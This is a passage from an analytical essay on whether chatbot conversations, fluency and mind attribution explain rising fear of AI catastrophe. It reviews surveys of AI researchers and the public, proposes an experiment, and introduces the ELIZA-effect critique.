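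People can also learn to stop trusting fluent text. *Reversing the Truth Effect* argues that people treat ease of processing as a sign of truth because the two usually go together. In a training phase, easy-to-process statements were false more often, and afterwards participants were less likely to believe easy statements. A user who keeps noticing a chatbot's confident mistakes might learn the same lesson.

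### Checking the answer on a new problem

Users can infer a chatbot's ability from its replies much more safely when they check what the replies say. Of the 845 fluent machines discussed earlier, 285 can reason and 560 can't. If each machine is given a problem that nobody has posed before, and 80% of the reasoners and 5% of the others solve it, then 228 reasoners and 28 non-reasoners succeed. The probability that a machine which solves the problem can reason is therefore 228 out of 256, or about 89%. Most of the evidence now comes from the machine's performance, which would be equally good evidence if the machine had answered in broken English.

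The problem has to be new. If a similar one appeared with its answer in the machines' training text, many non-reasoners might reproduce the solution. If 60% of them did, 336 non-reasoners would pass along with the 228 reasoners, and the credence would rise only from 34% to 40%. It is usually hard to tell how new a problem is, because nobody can read all of a large model's training text.

By this standard, the joke Hinton made up was a fairly good test, because he could judge whether the explanation was right, however elegantly it was worded. Agüera y Arcas also made up his dandelion story, but stories about jealous children are common and LaMDA might have drawn on them. GPT-4's bar exam result was also evidence of performance, and it showed an improvement over GPT-3.5 that someone comparing only the models' prose could easily have missed.

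Most users are in a weaker position than Hinton was with his joke, because they ask about things they don't already know. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after reading the model's answers. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, theirs was right in 33% of cases and the model's in 39%.

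## Attribution of mind and agency to chatbots

Someone who trusts a chatbot's answers may also come to feel that it understands the question or wants something. This feeling, called mind attribution, is the third mechanism in the psychological explanation. Only one survey has compared mind attribution with perceived danger from AI, and in it people who saw more of a mind in chatbots tended to see less danger. This seems surprising, because people fear a creature with its own plans in a way that they don't fear a spreadsheet.

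### Why people see minds in things

In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three reasons why people anthropomorphise, which Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues explain in *All Too Human?* (2024). First, people know far more about people than about anything else, so when something behaves a little like a person, a human explanation comes to mind before any other. Second, people want to understand and predict what is around them, and treating a puzzling thing as a person gives them a ready-made explanation. Third, people want company. In one experiment, participants whom researchers had made more aware of their own loneliness saw vaguely humanoid robots as markedly more human.

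A chatbot gives people all three reasons. It replies in the first person in a chat window, few users know how it works, and it is always available to talk. Bengio and Hinton did know how such programs work, so the theory predicts that they had less need than most people to explain a chatbot in human terms. But even experts can seldom trace why a large model gave a particular answer, so they still have some reason to explain it that way.

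People can also treat a machine socially without believing it is more than a machine. Akbulut and colleagues describe experiments from 1994 in which participants were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, although they knew they were dealing with machines.

Evolution may have made people too ready to detect agency, the capacity to plan and act towards goals. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, give the usual example of a rustle in the grass, which could be a lion or the wind. Suppose the chance of a lion is 1%, running away takes one unit of effort, and being caught does 1,000 units of harm. Staying put then has an expected loss of 10 units, so running is better. But the person who runs only needs to think that a lion is possible. The example therefore supports acting cautiously on weak signs of agency, but it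 doesn't by itself show that evolution gave people false beliefs.

Expectations also matter. Reinecke and colleagues describe a study in which participants walked through a virtual forest looking for other beings. There were none, but the researchers told some participants that the chance of meeting one was 95% and others that it was 5%. Participants reported more beings in mist than in clear conditions, but their expectations had a larger effect. Someone who opened GPT-4 in March 2023 after reading that it was close to general intelligence was in a similar position to the participants who were told 95%.

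Conversation is an especially strong cue that something is an agent. In another experiment, babies of 12 to 13 months watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which beeped in reply. When the box later rotated, the babies looked in the direction it faced, as they do with people but not with ordinary objects. According to Reinecke and colleagues, babies rely on conversation more than on whether a thing looks like a familiar creature or moves by itself. A chatbot could therefore plausibly seem like an agent to people who have only seen its text.

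### Agency and felt experience

"Having a mind" covers at least agency, which includes reasoning and planning, and felt experience, which includes sensations and emotions. Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner showed this in 2007 by looking at which mental capacities people tend to attribute together, and the ratings fell into these two groups. Something can have one without the other, such as a newborn baby, who feels hunger and pain but can't plan, or a company, which can plan but has no feelings.

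The fear that AI will act against people depends on attributing agency to it. The machines that Bostrom and Russell warned about could be dangerous without feeling anything. A program that suffered but couldn't plan would deserve sympathy and pose little threat. Lemoine's belief that LaMDA had feelings therefore gave him no reason to expect a catastrophe.

For chatbots, agency may need to be split into separate dimensions. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, asked 1,099 US adults how far current language models had each of 14 capacities. Having feelings and experiencing emotions grouped together, as Gray and colleagues would predict. Seeking power, having its own motivations and deciding its own goals formed a separate group, which Pauketat and colleagues call self-direction. Thinking analytically grouped with being friendly and keeping to goals that are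 safe for humans. People can therefore think a chatbot is clever without thinking it has its own aims, and a story about AI taking control requires both cleverness and aims.

Many people connect ability with feelings. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Most of the public thought an AI would need felt experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write a complex book. Most researchers did not think so for any task in the survey.

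The public's view can lead people to attribute too much to programs or too little. Someone who thinks that writing a complex book takes feelings may conclude that a program that writes one has them, while someone sure that programs feel nothing may conclude that they will never be capable enough to do much harm.

### How many people think chatbots have felt experience

In the best-known survey, Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked 300 US adults in July 2023 whether ChatGPT could have conscious experiences. About two-thirds thought it had some degree of consciousness, according to the University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works. More frequent users attributed more consciousness to it.

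The two-thirds figure overstates how many participants believed that ChatGPT is conscious. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (ChatGPT clearly has no conscious experiences) to 100 (it clearly does), and the figure includes everyone who chose 2 or higher. A person who chooses 5 is mostly expressing doubt. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, the researchers also acknowledged that people outside the field don't understand consciousness as a psychologist or neuroscientist would.

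Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, used the same scale to survey 410 US adults in July and August 2024. 43% chose 1, and half of all participants chose 6 or lower, but a minority gave high ratings, which raised the average to 21.5. Participants also rated ChatGPT on 20 specific capacities. Ratings averaged 59 out of 100 for capacities such as reasoning, planning and memory, and 12 for happiness, fear and other feelings.

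*Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports a similar survey of 1,736 people in Poland, where 74% attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT. Older and more educated people were slightly more sceptical. The paper explains the result using Epley and colleagues' three reasons, suggesting that people understand little about how the program works, find its behaviour very human, and have unmet social needs. This interpretation is reasonable, but a high percentage alone can't show which of the reasons matters.

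The figures were much lower when Dreksler and colleagues asked in May 2024 for the probability that any AI system had felt experience at that time. The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among AI researchers. Their median estimates for 2100 were much higher, at 60% and 70% respectively. If the researchers who became alarmed in 2023 were typical of their profession, few became alarmed because they thought GPT-4 could feel.

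The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has repeated its survey several times. Between 2021 and 2023, only nine of the 93 questions and combined scores it compared changed significantly. Mind attribution was one of them, and the rise was mainly in the belief that current AIs can think analytically. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, so it may have convinced people that machines can reason without convincing many more that machines can feel.

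The institute's next results, published in February 2026, came from interviews in November and December 2024. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report that 17% of a nationally representative sample of 1,099 US adults believed that sentient robots or AIs already existed, and another 38% were unsure. Much of the disagreement about how many people see a mind in chatbots comes from how researchers ask. The share of Americans was 17% with this yes-or-no question but a majority with a 100-point scale, although the scale was about ChatGPT alone.

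### The kinds of text that suggest a mind

Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI*, tried to find out which features of a chatbot's text make people see a mind in it. They took 99 passages from conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Three researchers scored each passage on eight features, such as empathy, logical reasoning and fluency. Then 123 South Korean adults, who knew that a machine had written the passages, rated how conscious the chatbot seemed in each one.

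The program seemed more conscious in passages where it reflected on its own internal states or expressed emotions, and less conscious in passages full of knowledge. Fluency made it seem more conscious to some people and less so to others.

Most of the evidence that impressed Bengio and Hinton, such as performance on a bar exam and the ability to explain a joke, mainly showed knowledge and reasoning. The features that raised ratings in the Korean study are much more like Sydney's declaration of love to Roose. This is some reason to think that the researchers were responding to the program's abilities, and that the sense of a mind with feelings had more influence on users like Roose.

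The participants in this study only read the passages, so people can see signs of consciousness in a conversation without taking part in it. This is slight evidence against the idea that talking has a special effect, but the study had no group of people who held the conversations themselves.

### Why studies of frequent users disagree

If conversation makes people attribute minds to chatbots, the most frequent users should do so most. Five studies relevant to this prediction disagree. One of them, the undergraduate thesis *Factors Involved On The Attribution Of Consciousness To Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Sakakibara Olgini Capello, University of Central Florida, 2025), found that frequent users attributed less consciousness to ChatGPT. It also found that a general tendency to anthropomorphise was strongly related to attributing consciousness to ChatGPT.

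| Study | Participants | Relation between use and mind attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming | 300 US adults | Frequent ChatGPT users attributed more consciousness |
| Kang and colleagues | 123 South Korean adults | Frequent chatbot users thought consciousness more likely |
| Colombatto and colleagues | 410 US adults | No clear relation for chatbots; users of companion apps attributed more |
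| Sakakibara Olgini Capello | 220 US undergraduates | Frequent users attributed less consciousness |
| Pauketat and colleagues | 2,609 US adults in two samples | People more exposed to AI attributed more mind, but the more exposed sample attributed less |

Part of the explanation is that "use" covers different things, from getting spreadsheet formulas to seeking companionship. In the 2024 study by Colombatto and colleagues, people who more often used "social AI", meaning companionship apps such as Replika, attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT. Each step up on an eight-step scale of use, from never to more than once a day, was associated with a consciousness rating 4.5 points higher out of 100. After the researchers adjusted for social AI use, ordinary chatbot use had no clear association with the ratings. If people who use Replika also tend to use ChatGPT, a survey that covers only ChatGPT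 use could find a link that comes from the companion apps.

*Digital Companionship* (2025) supports this explanation. Replika users gave their chatbot an average score of 5.74 for having a mind, while ChatGPT users gave theirs 3.81, a difference of more than one standard deviation. But people who choose Replika may differ from ChatGPT users to begin with, and Replika's makers design it to seem like a companion.

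The samples also differ in ways that nobody measured. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the same survey to their representative sample and to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. Far more of the Prolific group had talked to an AI (64%, against 29%), yet they attributed less mind to AI on average. Within the data, people with more exposure to AI attributed more mind to it, so something else about the Prolific group, which the researchers could not identify, must have outweighed their exposure. Undergraduates in Florida may be unusual in the same way, which would explain why the more frequent users among them attributed less mind to AI.

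Even if the five studies agreed, they wouldn't show that using a chatbot changes what people believe. Someone who already senses a mind in a chatbot has more reason to keep talking to it, and a lonely person may talk to it more and be more inclined to see a mind in it. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time or randomly assign who uses a chatbot to separate these possibilities.

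The closest thing to such a test is an earlier study, cited by Colombatto and colleagues, in which people attributed more mental capacities to ChatGPT after seeing as few as three of its answers. Colombatto and colleagues' own experiment included another small test by accident. Half the participants, chosen at random, rated ChatGPT's mind before a quiz in which they received its supposed advice, and the other half rated it afterwards. Those who had already seen the advice gave ChatGPT 24 points for consciousness on average, against 19 for the others. The difference was barely significant by the usual test, and the researchers' other analysis found no real evidence of one. The advice was only the name of a country, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of conversation.

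### Belief, figure of speech or passing impression

When someone says that ChatGPT thinks, or ticks a box to say that it is conscious, it's often hard to know whether they mean it literally. They may be speaking as people do when they say that a car doesn't want to start, which nobody takes literally. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that the same words might express.

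People who talk or act as if chatbots have minds believe it to different degrees, and some don't believe it at all. The company behind Replika advertises an "empathetic friend" that cares, but states on another page that Replika is not sentient. A survey respondent may choose the answer that seems expected, and a member of an online fan group may say so out of loyalty. Other people imagine that chatbots have minds, as they would with a cartoon character, or treat chatbots as conscious just in case, without judging that they are. Further along the range, some people half believe it, some believe it but would change their minds if shown good evidence, and some protect the belief from evidence. Peters puts delusions at the far end.

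Peters thinks that some sincere beliefs of this kind are not foolish. A first-time user who knows little about AI has some reason to think that a program that talks like a person is conscious, because people ordinarily judge consciousness from behaviour. Whether the belief is foolish depends on whether the user gives it up after learning more.

To tell these attitudes apart, a researcher would need to find out whether people reason from the claim, act on it and keep it despite evidence against it. Peters notes that the surveys have relied entirely on self-reports. A person might deny that a chatbot is conscious and still feel guilty about insulting it, and a questionnaire would record only the denial.

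Colombatto and colleagues tested whether people's views of ChatGPT's mind predicted how often they took its advice. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change each answer after seeing advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time. People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who attributed more feelings to it took its advice slightly less often. People who thought it more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but were no more likely to follow its advice. The belief that ChatGPT is intelligent therefore seems to guide behaviour, but people who call it conscious may often not mean it literally.

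A person can have a passing impression that a chatbot has a mind and still reject it. Roose wrote that Sydney was not sentient, but he still lost sleep. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) surveyed thousands of people in more than 70 countries and found that 36% had at some time felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. That is about twice the share of Americans who told the Sentience Institute that sentient AI exists. The samples and wording differ too much for an exact comparison, but it makes sense that more people have had the feeling than hold the belief. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review of earlier research in which people regularly attributed beliefs and goals to systems while acknowledging that the systems had none.

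Talking this way also has a practical use. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that people can predict what ChatGPT will write quite well by treating it as a helpful assistant with beliefs and goals. Chess players do the same when they say that a program wants to attack the queen. They can prepare for the attack without thinking that the program feels any desire. A description in terms of goals can therefore help people judge whether an AI might harm them, even if it is only a figure of speech, so long as it predicts what the system will do.

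### Mind attribution and worry about catastrophe

Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether seeing a mind in a chatbot makes people think an AI catastrophe is more likely. The closest evidence is the 2023 survey by Pauketat and colleagues, which measured both. It scored perceived risk using three statements, including "AI is likely to cause human extinction". On average, participants who attributed more mind to language models scored lower for perceived risk, trusted AI more and felt more positive about it.

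This is the opposite of what the psychological explanation requires, but it isn't decisive. The mind attribution score averaged all 14 capacities, which included being friendly with humans and upholding human values as well as seeking power. Anyone who thinks ChatGPT is friendly and has safe goals will get a high score and worry less. Someone who thinks it secretly wants power but has no human values could get a middling score and be terrified. Self-direction is the part of mind attribution that matters most here, but Pauketat and colleagues left its relation to fear to future research.

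In the institute's surveys, both mind attribution and the perceived threat of AI rose between 2021 and 2023. This doesn't establish that one caused the other, since two national averages can rise together for separate reasons. When Pauketat and colleagues compared individuals in 2023, those who attributed more mind to AI perceived it as less of a threat.

Dreksler and colleagues found that 59% of the public and 46% of AI researchers agreed that AI systems with felt experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it. Perhaps those who agreed assume that a being with feelings would also have motives of its own. The question was about a hypothetical system, though, so the answers don't show that anyone became more worried about the chatbots they were using.

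Even for people who hold this view, attributing feelings to AI can justify only a limited rise in worry. Let $F$ mean that the AI systems of the future will have felt experience. Then

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(F)\,P(\text{catastrophe} \mid F) + P(\text{not } F)\,P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{not } F)$$

Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if AI has feelings and 10% if it doesn't, and at first thinks there is a 5% chance that it will have them. Her overall estimate is 10.5%. If a long talk with a chatbot raises that 5% to 50%, her overall estimate rises to 15%. Becoming more confident that AI will have feelings can't by itself raise her overall estimate above 20%.

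A change of mind about whether AI will pursue goals of its own could have a much larger effect. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool may put the chance of catastrophe near zero if it never pursues its own goals, and at 30% if it does. If she went from thinking such goals were 5% likely to 50% likely, her overall estimate of catastrophe would rise from about 1.5% to about 15%. Researchers could test for this effect by giving two groups the same chatbot, having it talk about its own plans with one group and stick to the task with the other, and then asking both groups how likely a catastrophe is.

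## Whether people who use chatbots worry more about AI

If talking to chatbots makes people fear a catastrophe, the effect should appear in large groups, not only in the few people journalists interviewed. AI researchers should have become more worried between 2022 and 2023, and members of the public who use chatbots should worry more than similar people who don't. Surveys of researchers give little support to the first prediction. The second is harder to check because a large recent survey of Americans doesn't compare the worries of users and non-users.

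### AI researchers before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked AI researchers nearly the same questions a few months before ChatGPT came out and again after GPT-4. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) drew responses between June and August 2022 from 738 people who had recently published at two leading conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers from five conferences and a journal in October 2023. About one in six of the people contacted took part each time.

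Both surveys asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent answered only some of the questions, so the table gives the number of answers where the surveys report it.

| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which such machines have a 50% chance of existing | 2060 | 2047 |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 answers) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 answers) |
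| Chance that people's inability to control AI causes it | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 answers) | Median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 answers) |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming such machines exist | Median 5%, mean 14% (559 answers) | Median 5%, mean 9% (2,704 answers) |

The expected date moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, after moving only one year closer between 2016 and 2022. The estimates of danger hardly changed, except that the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, a statistically significant drop. The typical researcher therefore seems to have changed their estimate of the date but not of the danger, while Bengio and Hinton changed their minds about both.

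This is roughly what we would expect if the chatbots gave people evidence about capability and little else. The question about extinction had no deadline. Someone who now expects powerful AI in 2047 instead of 2060 has learned almost nothing about whether it will ever arrive, so her answer should barely change unless she also thinks an earlier arrival is more dangerous. A question about extinction within 20 years might well have shown a rise. In 2023, Grace and colleagues added a version with a limit of 100 years, but they have no 2022 answer to compare it with.

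The date itself is a poor forecast because it depends heavily on the wording. When the researchers asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the 2023 answer was 2116. But that date had also moved closer, from 2164, so the change appears with both wordings.

These averages could hide a small rise in worry. Answers to the extinction question had a standard deviation of about 22 or 23 percentage points, and with only 149 answers in 2022, the true change in the mean could plausibly be anything from a fall of three points to a rise of four. Given that spread, the average effect of vividness in Blondé and Girandola's meta-analysis, 0.31 standard deviations, would be a rise of about seven points, and their lower figure of 0.17 would be a rise of just under four. If the chatbots had raised worry across the whole profession by seven points, and nothing had reduced it at the same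 time, the rise should have shown up in the surveys, but a rise of just under four points can't be ruled out.

A few dramatic conversions would also barely change the mean. If 20 in every 1,000 researchers raised their estimate from 5% to 50%, it would rise by less than one percentage point. Grace and colleagues thank Bengio by name as a participant, and AI Impacts thanks Agüera y Arcas for taking part in 2022, so the surveys did reach people like those who told their stories in public, though they were a very small part of the sample.

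The two surveys mostly sampled different people, which is a weakness, although Grace and colleagues checked some answers from the two conferences that both surveys covered and found them very similar to the full sample's. Following the same individuals would be better. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that did this with people who had answered in 2016, and the combined forecast for human-level AI had moved later, from 2062 to 2076. That makes the jump towards 2047 more striking, although the 2019 survey worded many of its questions differently.

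It's unclear why the researchers' estimates of danger didn't change. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Such experts could have been astonished by GPT-4 without sharing the premise about control that led Bengio to connect capability with danger. But according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so they had not dismissed the danger.

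The surveys can't separate the effects of talking to chatbots from those of the news, since researchers had been exposed to plenty of both by October 2023. Either might have led them to expect an earlier date. The surveys show no clear rise in concern about the danger, so neither the chatbots nor the alarm of famous colleagues seems to have made the average researcher much more worried about extinction.

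### Users and non-users among the public

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has tracked the public's use of ChatGPT since 2023. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes its most recent survey, which covered 5,119 US adults in February 2026. In that survey, 44% said they used ChatGPT, up from 18% in July 2023, although the wording of the question had changed. About half used some chatbot, and a quarter used one every day.

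Forty percent of Americans thought AI's effect on society over the next 20 years would be negative, and 16% thought it would be positive. A person could answer "negative" because of job losses or scams without ever having thought about extinction. Gottfried and colleagues give no earlier answers to the same question, so their report can't show whether this worry grew along with chatbot use.

Pew surveyed 2,605 chatbot users and 2,502 non-users, enough to compare the two groups well, but its report doesn't show how many in each group expected harm. It does break down both use and expectations by age, and adults under 30 were the most likely both to use chatbots and to expect harm to society. Randal Olson, an AI researcher, concluded from this in *The people who use AI the most are also the most worried* that heavy users see the benefits and the harms up close and that the harms make the stronger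 impression.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Pew's figures for other groups, given here as percentages of each group, show how much depends on which age is chosen.

| Group | Use chatbots | Expect AI to harm society |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 66 | 48 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 61 | 39 |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 42 | 38 |
| Aged 65 or over | 23 | 35 |
| Lower income | 41 | 40 |
| Middle income | 49 | 42 |
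| Upper income | 66 | 33 |
| White | 46 | 43 |
| Hispanic | 49 | 36 |
| Black | 49 | 35 |
| Asian | 70 | 24 |

Upper-income people use chatbots as much as people under 30, yet they are the least likely of the three income groups to expect harm. Asian adults use chatbots more than any other group in the table and worry least. Someone who looked only at income or race would conclude, with as much justification as Olson, that using chatbots makes people calmer. The pattern by age also depends on how use is measured. People aged 30 to 49 worry less than people under 30, but in Olson's own figures slightly more of them use chatbots daily (34% compared with 31%).

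Statisticians call this mistake the ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from figures about groups. Of every 100 adults under 30, 66 use chatbots and 48 expect harm, but Pew's published figures don't show how many do both. If all 34 non-users expect harm, only 14 of the 66 users do, or 21%. If none of the non-users expect it, 48 of the users do, or 73%. The share of users who expect harm could be anywhere in that range.

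Users could even be less worried at every age. Take 100 people under 30 and 100 people aged 65 or over, and suppose that the following numbers expect harm:

- 24 of the 66 young users (36%) and 24 of the 34 young non-users (71%)
- 4 of the 23 older users (17%) and 31 of the 77 older non-users (40%)

The totals are 48 and 35, the same as in Pew's survey, although users are much calmer than non-users in both age groups. The difference between the young and the old would then have to come from something other than chatbots. Olson himself suggests one such cause, that young people are entering a job market in which AI may do the work beginners used to do.

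Pew could settle whether chatbot users worry more about AI by publishing its results separately for users and non-users. That still wouldn't show that chatbots change what people believe, because people who worry about AI may avoid using it. Of the non-users in Pew's survey, 54% gave concern about their personal information as a major reason for not using chatbots, and 45% gave distrust of the answers. Users might therefore be less worried even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Pew draws its samples from a standing panel, so it could get better evidence by surveying the same people again and comparing those who had since started using chatbots with those who had not.

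Pew publishes one comparison between individuals that has some bearing on the question. Among people who had heard or read a lot about AI, 39% expected harm to society, compared with 41% of those who had heard a little. The first group was also more likely to expect benefits (20% against 13%) and less likely to be unsure. Greater awareness didn't go with greater worry, though people can hear a lot about AI without using it.

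The survey could also be used to test the availability heuristic. When asked what kind of AI came to mind first, 29% of respondents named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. If the heuristic applies, people who named robots or science fiction should expect more harm than those who named chatbots, which anyone with the individual answers could check.

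### Experiments on exposure

Some recent experiments on chatbots do use random assignment, but they vary something other than whether a conversation takes place.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants rated their general trust in AI before and after at least three exchanges with a language model aimed at changing their views on some topic. A randomly chosen group saw a warning beforehand. Because everyone talked to the model, the study can measure the warning's effect on trust, but it has no comparison group for the effect of the conversation itself.

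*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a longer trial in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice, and to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. Before and after, participants said whether they would rather talk to an AI or a person about personal matters. Here too everyone used the chatbot, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to estimate a risk. But the same design could test whether attributing a mind to AI causes worry. If it does, a month of personal conversation in an expressive voice should change people's estimates of catastrophe more than a month of impersonal text.

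*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured estimates of catastrophe before and after a talk rather than a chatbot conversation. It surveyed the audience at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who runs a non-profit concerned with AI risk, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI could cause extinction. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. People chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment if companies went on largely unimpeded.

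Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range. Estimates rose by an average of 12 points among people who had heard only a little about the arguments and by three points among those who had heard a great deal. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them.

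This is modest evidence that arguments can change people's beliefs without a chatbot. Bayes' rule would also predict this pattern, since people who already knew the arguments had less to learn. But the study had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and some people may have felt they should agree with the speaker, who was also one of the study's two authors. A live speaker is also more vivid than a book.

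Another result from the Harvard survey makes it doubtful that such a change lasts. Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between the estimates of newcomers and those of people who had already heard a great deal about the arguments before they arrived. If hearing the arguments raised estimates permanently, the newcomers' estimates should have been lower. The newcomers may have been unusually worried people, which would explain why they came, or the effect of earlier talks and books may have worn off.

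### An experiment that would test the claim

A limited search found no experiment that randomly assigned people to use a chatbot and then measured how likely they thought a catastrophe was, though one may exist. The main difficulty in designing such an experiment is giving everyone the same information. One group could spend an hour using a chatbot for tasks they choose, while researchers record each session. Participants in a second group would each watch one recording. A third group would read an accurate written account of a session, including the chatbot's mistakes, and a fourth would spend the hour on something unrelated.

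All four groups would answer three kinds of question before the session, straight afterwards and a month later. They would predict which new problems the chatbot could solve, and the researchers could score those predictions. They would also say when they expect AI to match people at most intellectual work, and estimate the chance of catastrophe, both overall and if AI does reach that level.

Comparing readers with the unrelated group would show the effect of the information, and comparing users with readers would show what conversation adds. If users also predicted the chatbot's performance less accurately than readers did, that would be evidence of distortion. More accurate predictions would suggest that users had learned something the written account did not convey.

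Half of each group should also read a short version of Bostrom's argument about control before they start. If Bengio's experience is typical, the chatbot should raise estimates of the risk of catastrophe mainly among people who have read the argument. If vividness or the sense of talking to a mind is enough, the chatbot should raise the others' estimates too.

The experiment would need many people, because estimates of extinction vary so much. A common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is

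$$n \approx \frac{16 \times (\text{standard deviation})^2}{(\text{difference})^2}$$

If the standard deviation is 23 points, as it was among the researchers in 2023, detecting a four-point difference would require about 530 people in each group, or more than 4,000 across the eight groups. Asking people both before and after should reduce that number somewhat.

No experiment can now reproduce the surprise people felt when ChatGPT was released in late 2022. About half of American adults already use chatbots, and the rest are an unusual group, since 60% of them say lack of interest is a major reason they don't. Researchers could still give regular users a much more capable system than the one they know, which is closer to what happened to Bengio between ChatGPT and GPT-4.

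## The criticism that the alarm was an ELIZA effect, and the replies

No experiment has tested whether chatbots distort people's estimates of AI risk, so the argument has relied mostly on comparison with ELIZA, a 1960s program that could hold a conversation without understanding it. Several AI researchers said in 2023 that people alarmed by GPT-4 had made the same mistake as ELIZA's users.

### How ELIZA produced a reply

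Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA between 1964 and 1966, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. The user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to the computer, and the program typed a reply. Weizenbaum (1966) published the rules behind the replies in the paper *ELIZA*, hoping that readers who saw them would stop being impressed.

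Suppose the user typed "It seems that you hate me". ELIZA scanned the sentence for keywords and found "you". It then tried the templates stored with that keyword. One matched any sentence with "you" somewhere before "me", and it split this one into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". Following a rule attached to the template, the program printed "What makes you think I", then the third part, then "you", which gave the reply "What makes you think I hate you". The program would have treated any other verb the same way, including a made-up one.

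If ELIZA found no keyword, it printed a stock remark or went back to something the user had typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user says near the start that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types only "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. A therapist who said this would seem to have been listening carefully, but ELIZA probably went back to the earlier remark because it found no keyword in "Bullies".

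Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can "assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users likewise credited it with knowledge and reasoning that they were supplying themselves. According to a well-known story, when Weizenbaum told his secretary he could read the records of the conversations, she protested that this invaded her privacy.

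Hofstadter wrote about this mistake in a 1995 preface. *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers* (Dillon, 2019) quotes his definition of the ELIZA effect as people's tendency to "read far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols assembled by computers. His example was a program that supposedly made an analogy between heat flowing through a metal bar and water flowing through a pipe. He objected that the program had no concepts and no permanent knowledge about anything, in a passage quoted in *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers Review* (Harkness, 2017). According to the course notes *CCM*, he thought a computer must at least know that water is a wet, colourless liquid to make an analogy about it. In this program, "water" was a string of letters that happened to match an English word.

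Because Hofstadter's definition includes the words "than is warranted", nobody can call a reaction an ELIZA effect without first deciding how much understanding the program has. That was easy to decide for ELIZA. GPT-4 was a harder case by Hofstadter's own test, because it could say that water is wet and explain why it runs downhill and how a pipe resembles a wire.

### The argument and the people who made it

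Applied to the alarm of 2023, the criticism has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Fluent text makes people attribute understanding and goals to the program that wrote it.
2. GPT-4 had neither.
3. Experts can fall for the illusion too.
4. The alarm therefore came from the illusion, and not from evidence of danger.

No single critic set it out in this form, and some of them accepted only part of it.

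Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, did the most to defend the second premise. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment, which Weil retells in a New York magazine profile of Bender. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which words tend to follow which, though it has never seen anything the words refer to. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. The octopus manages small talk, but when the other speaker faces an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller concluded that a program can't learn what words mean from text alone.

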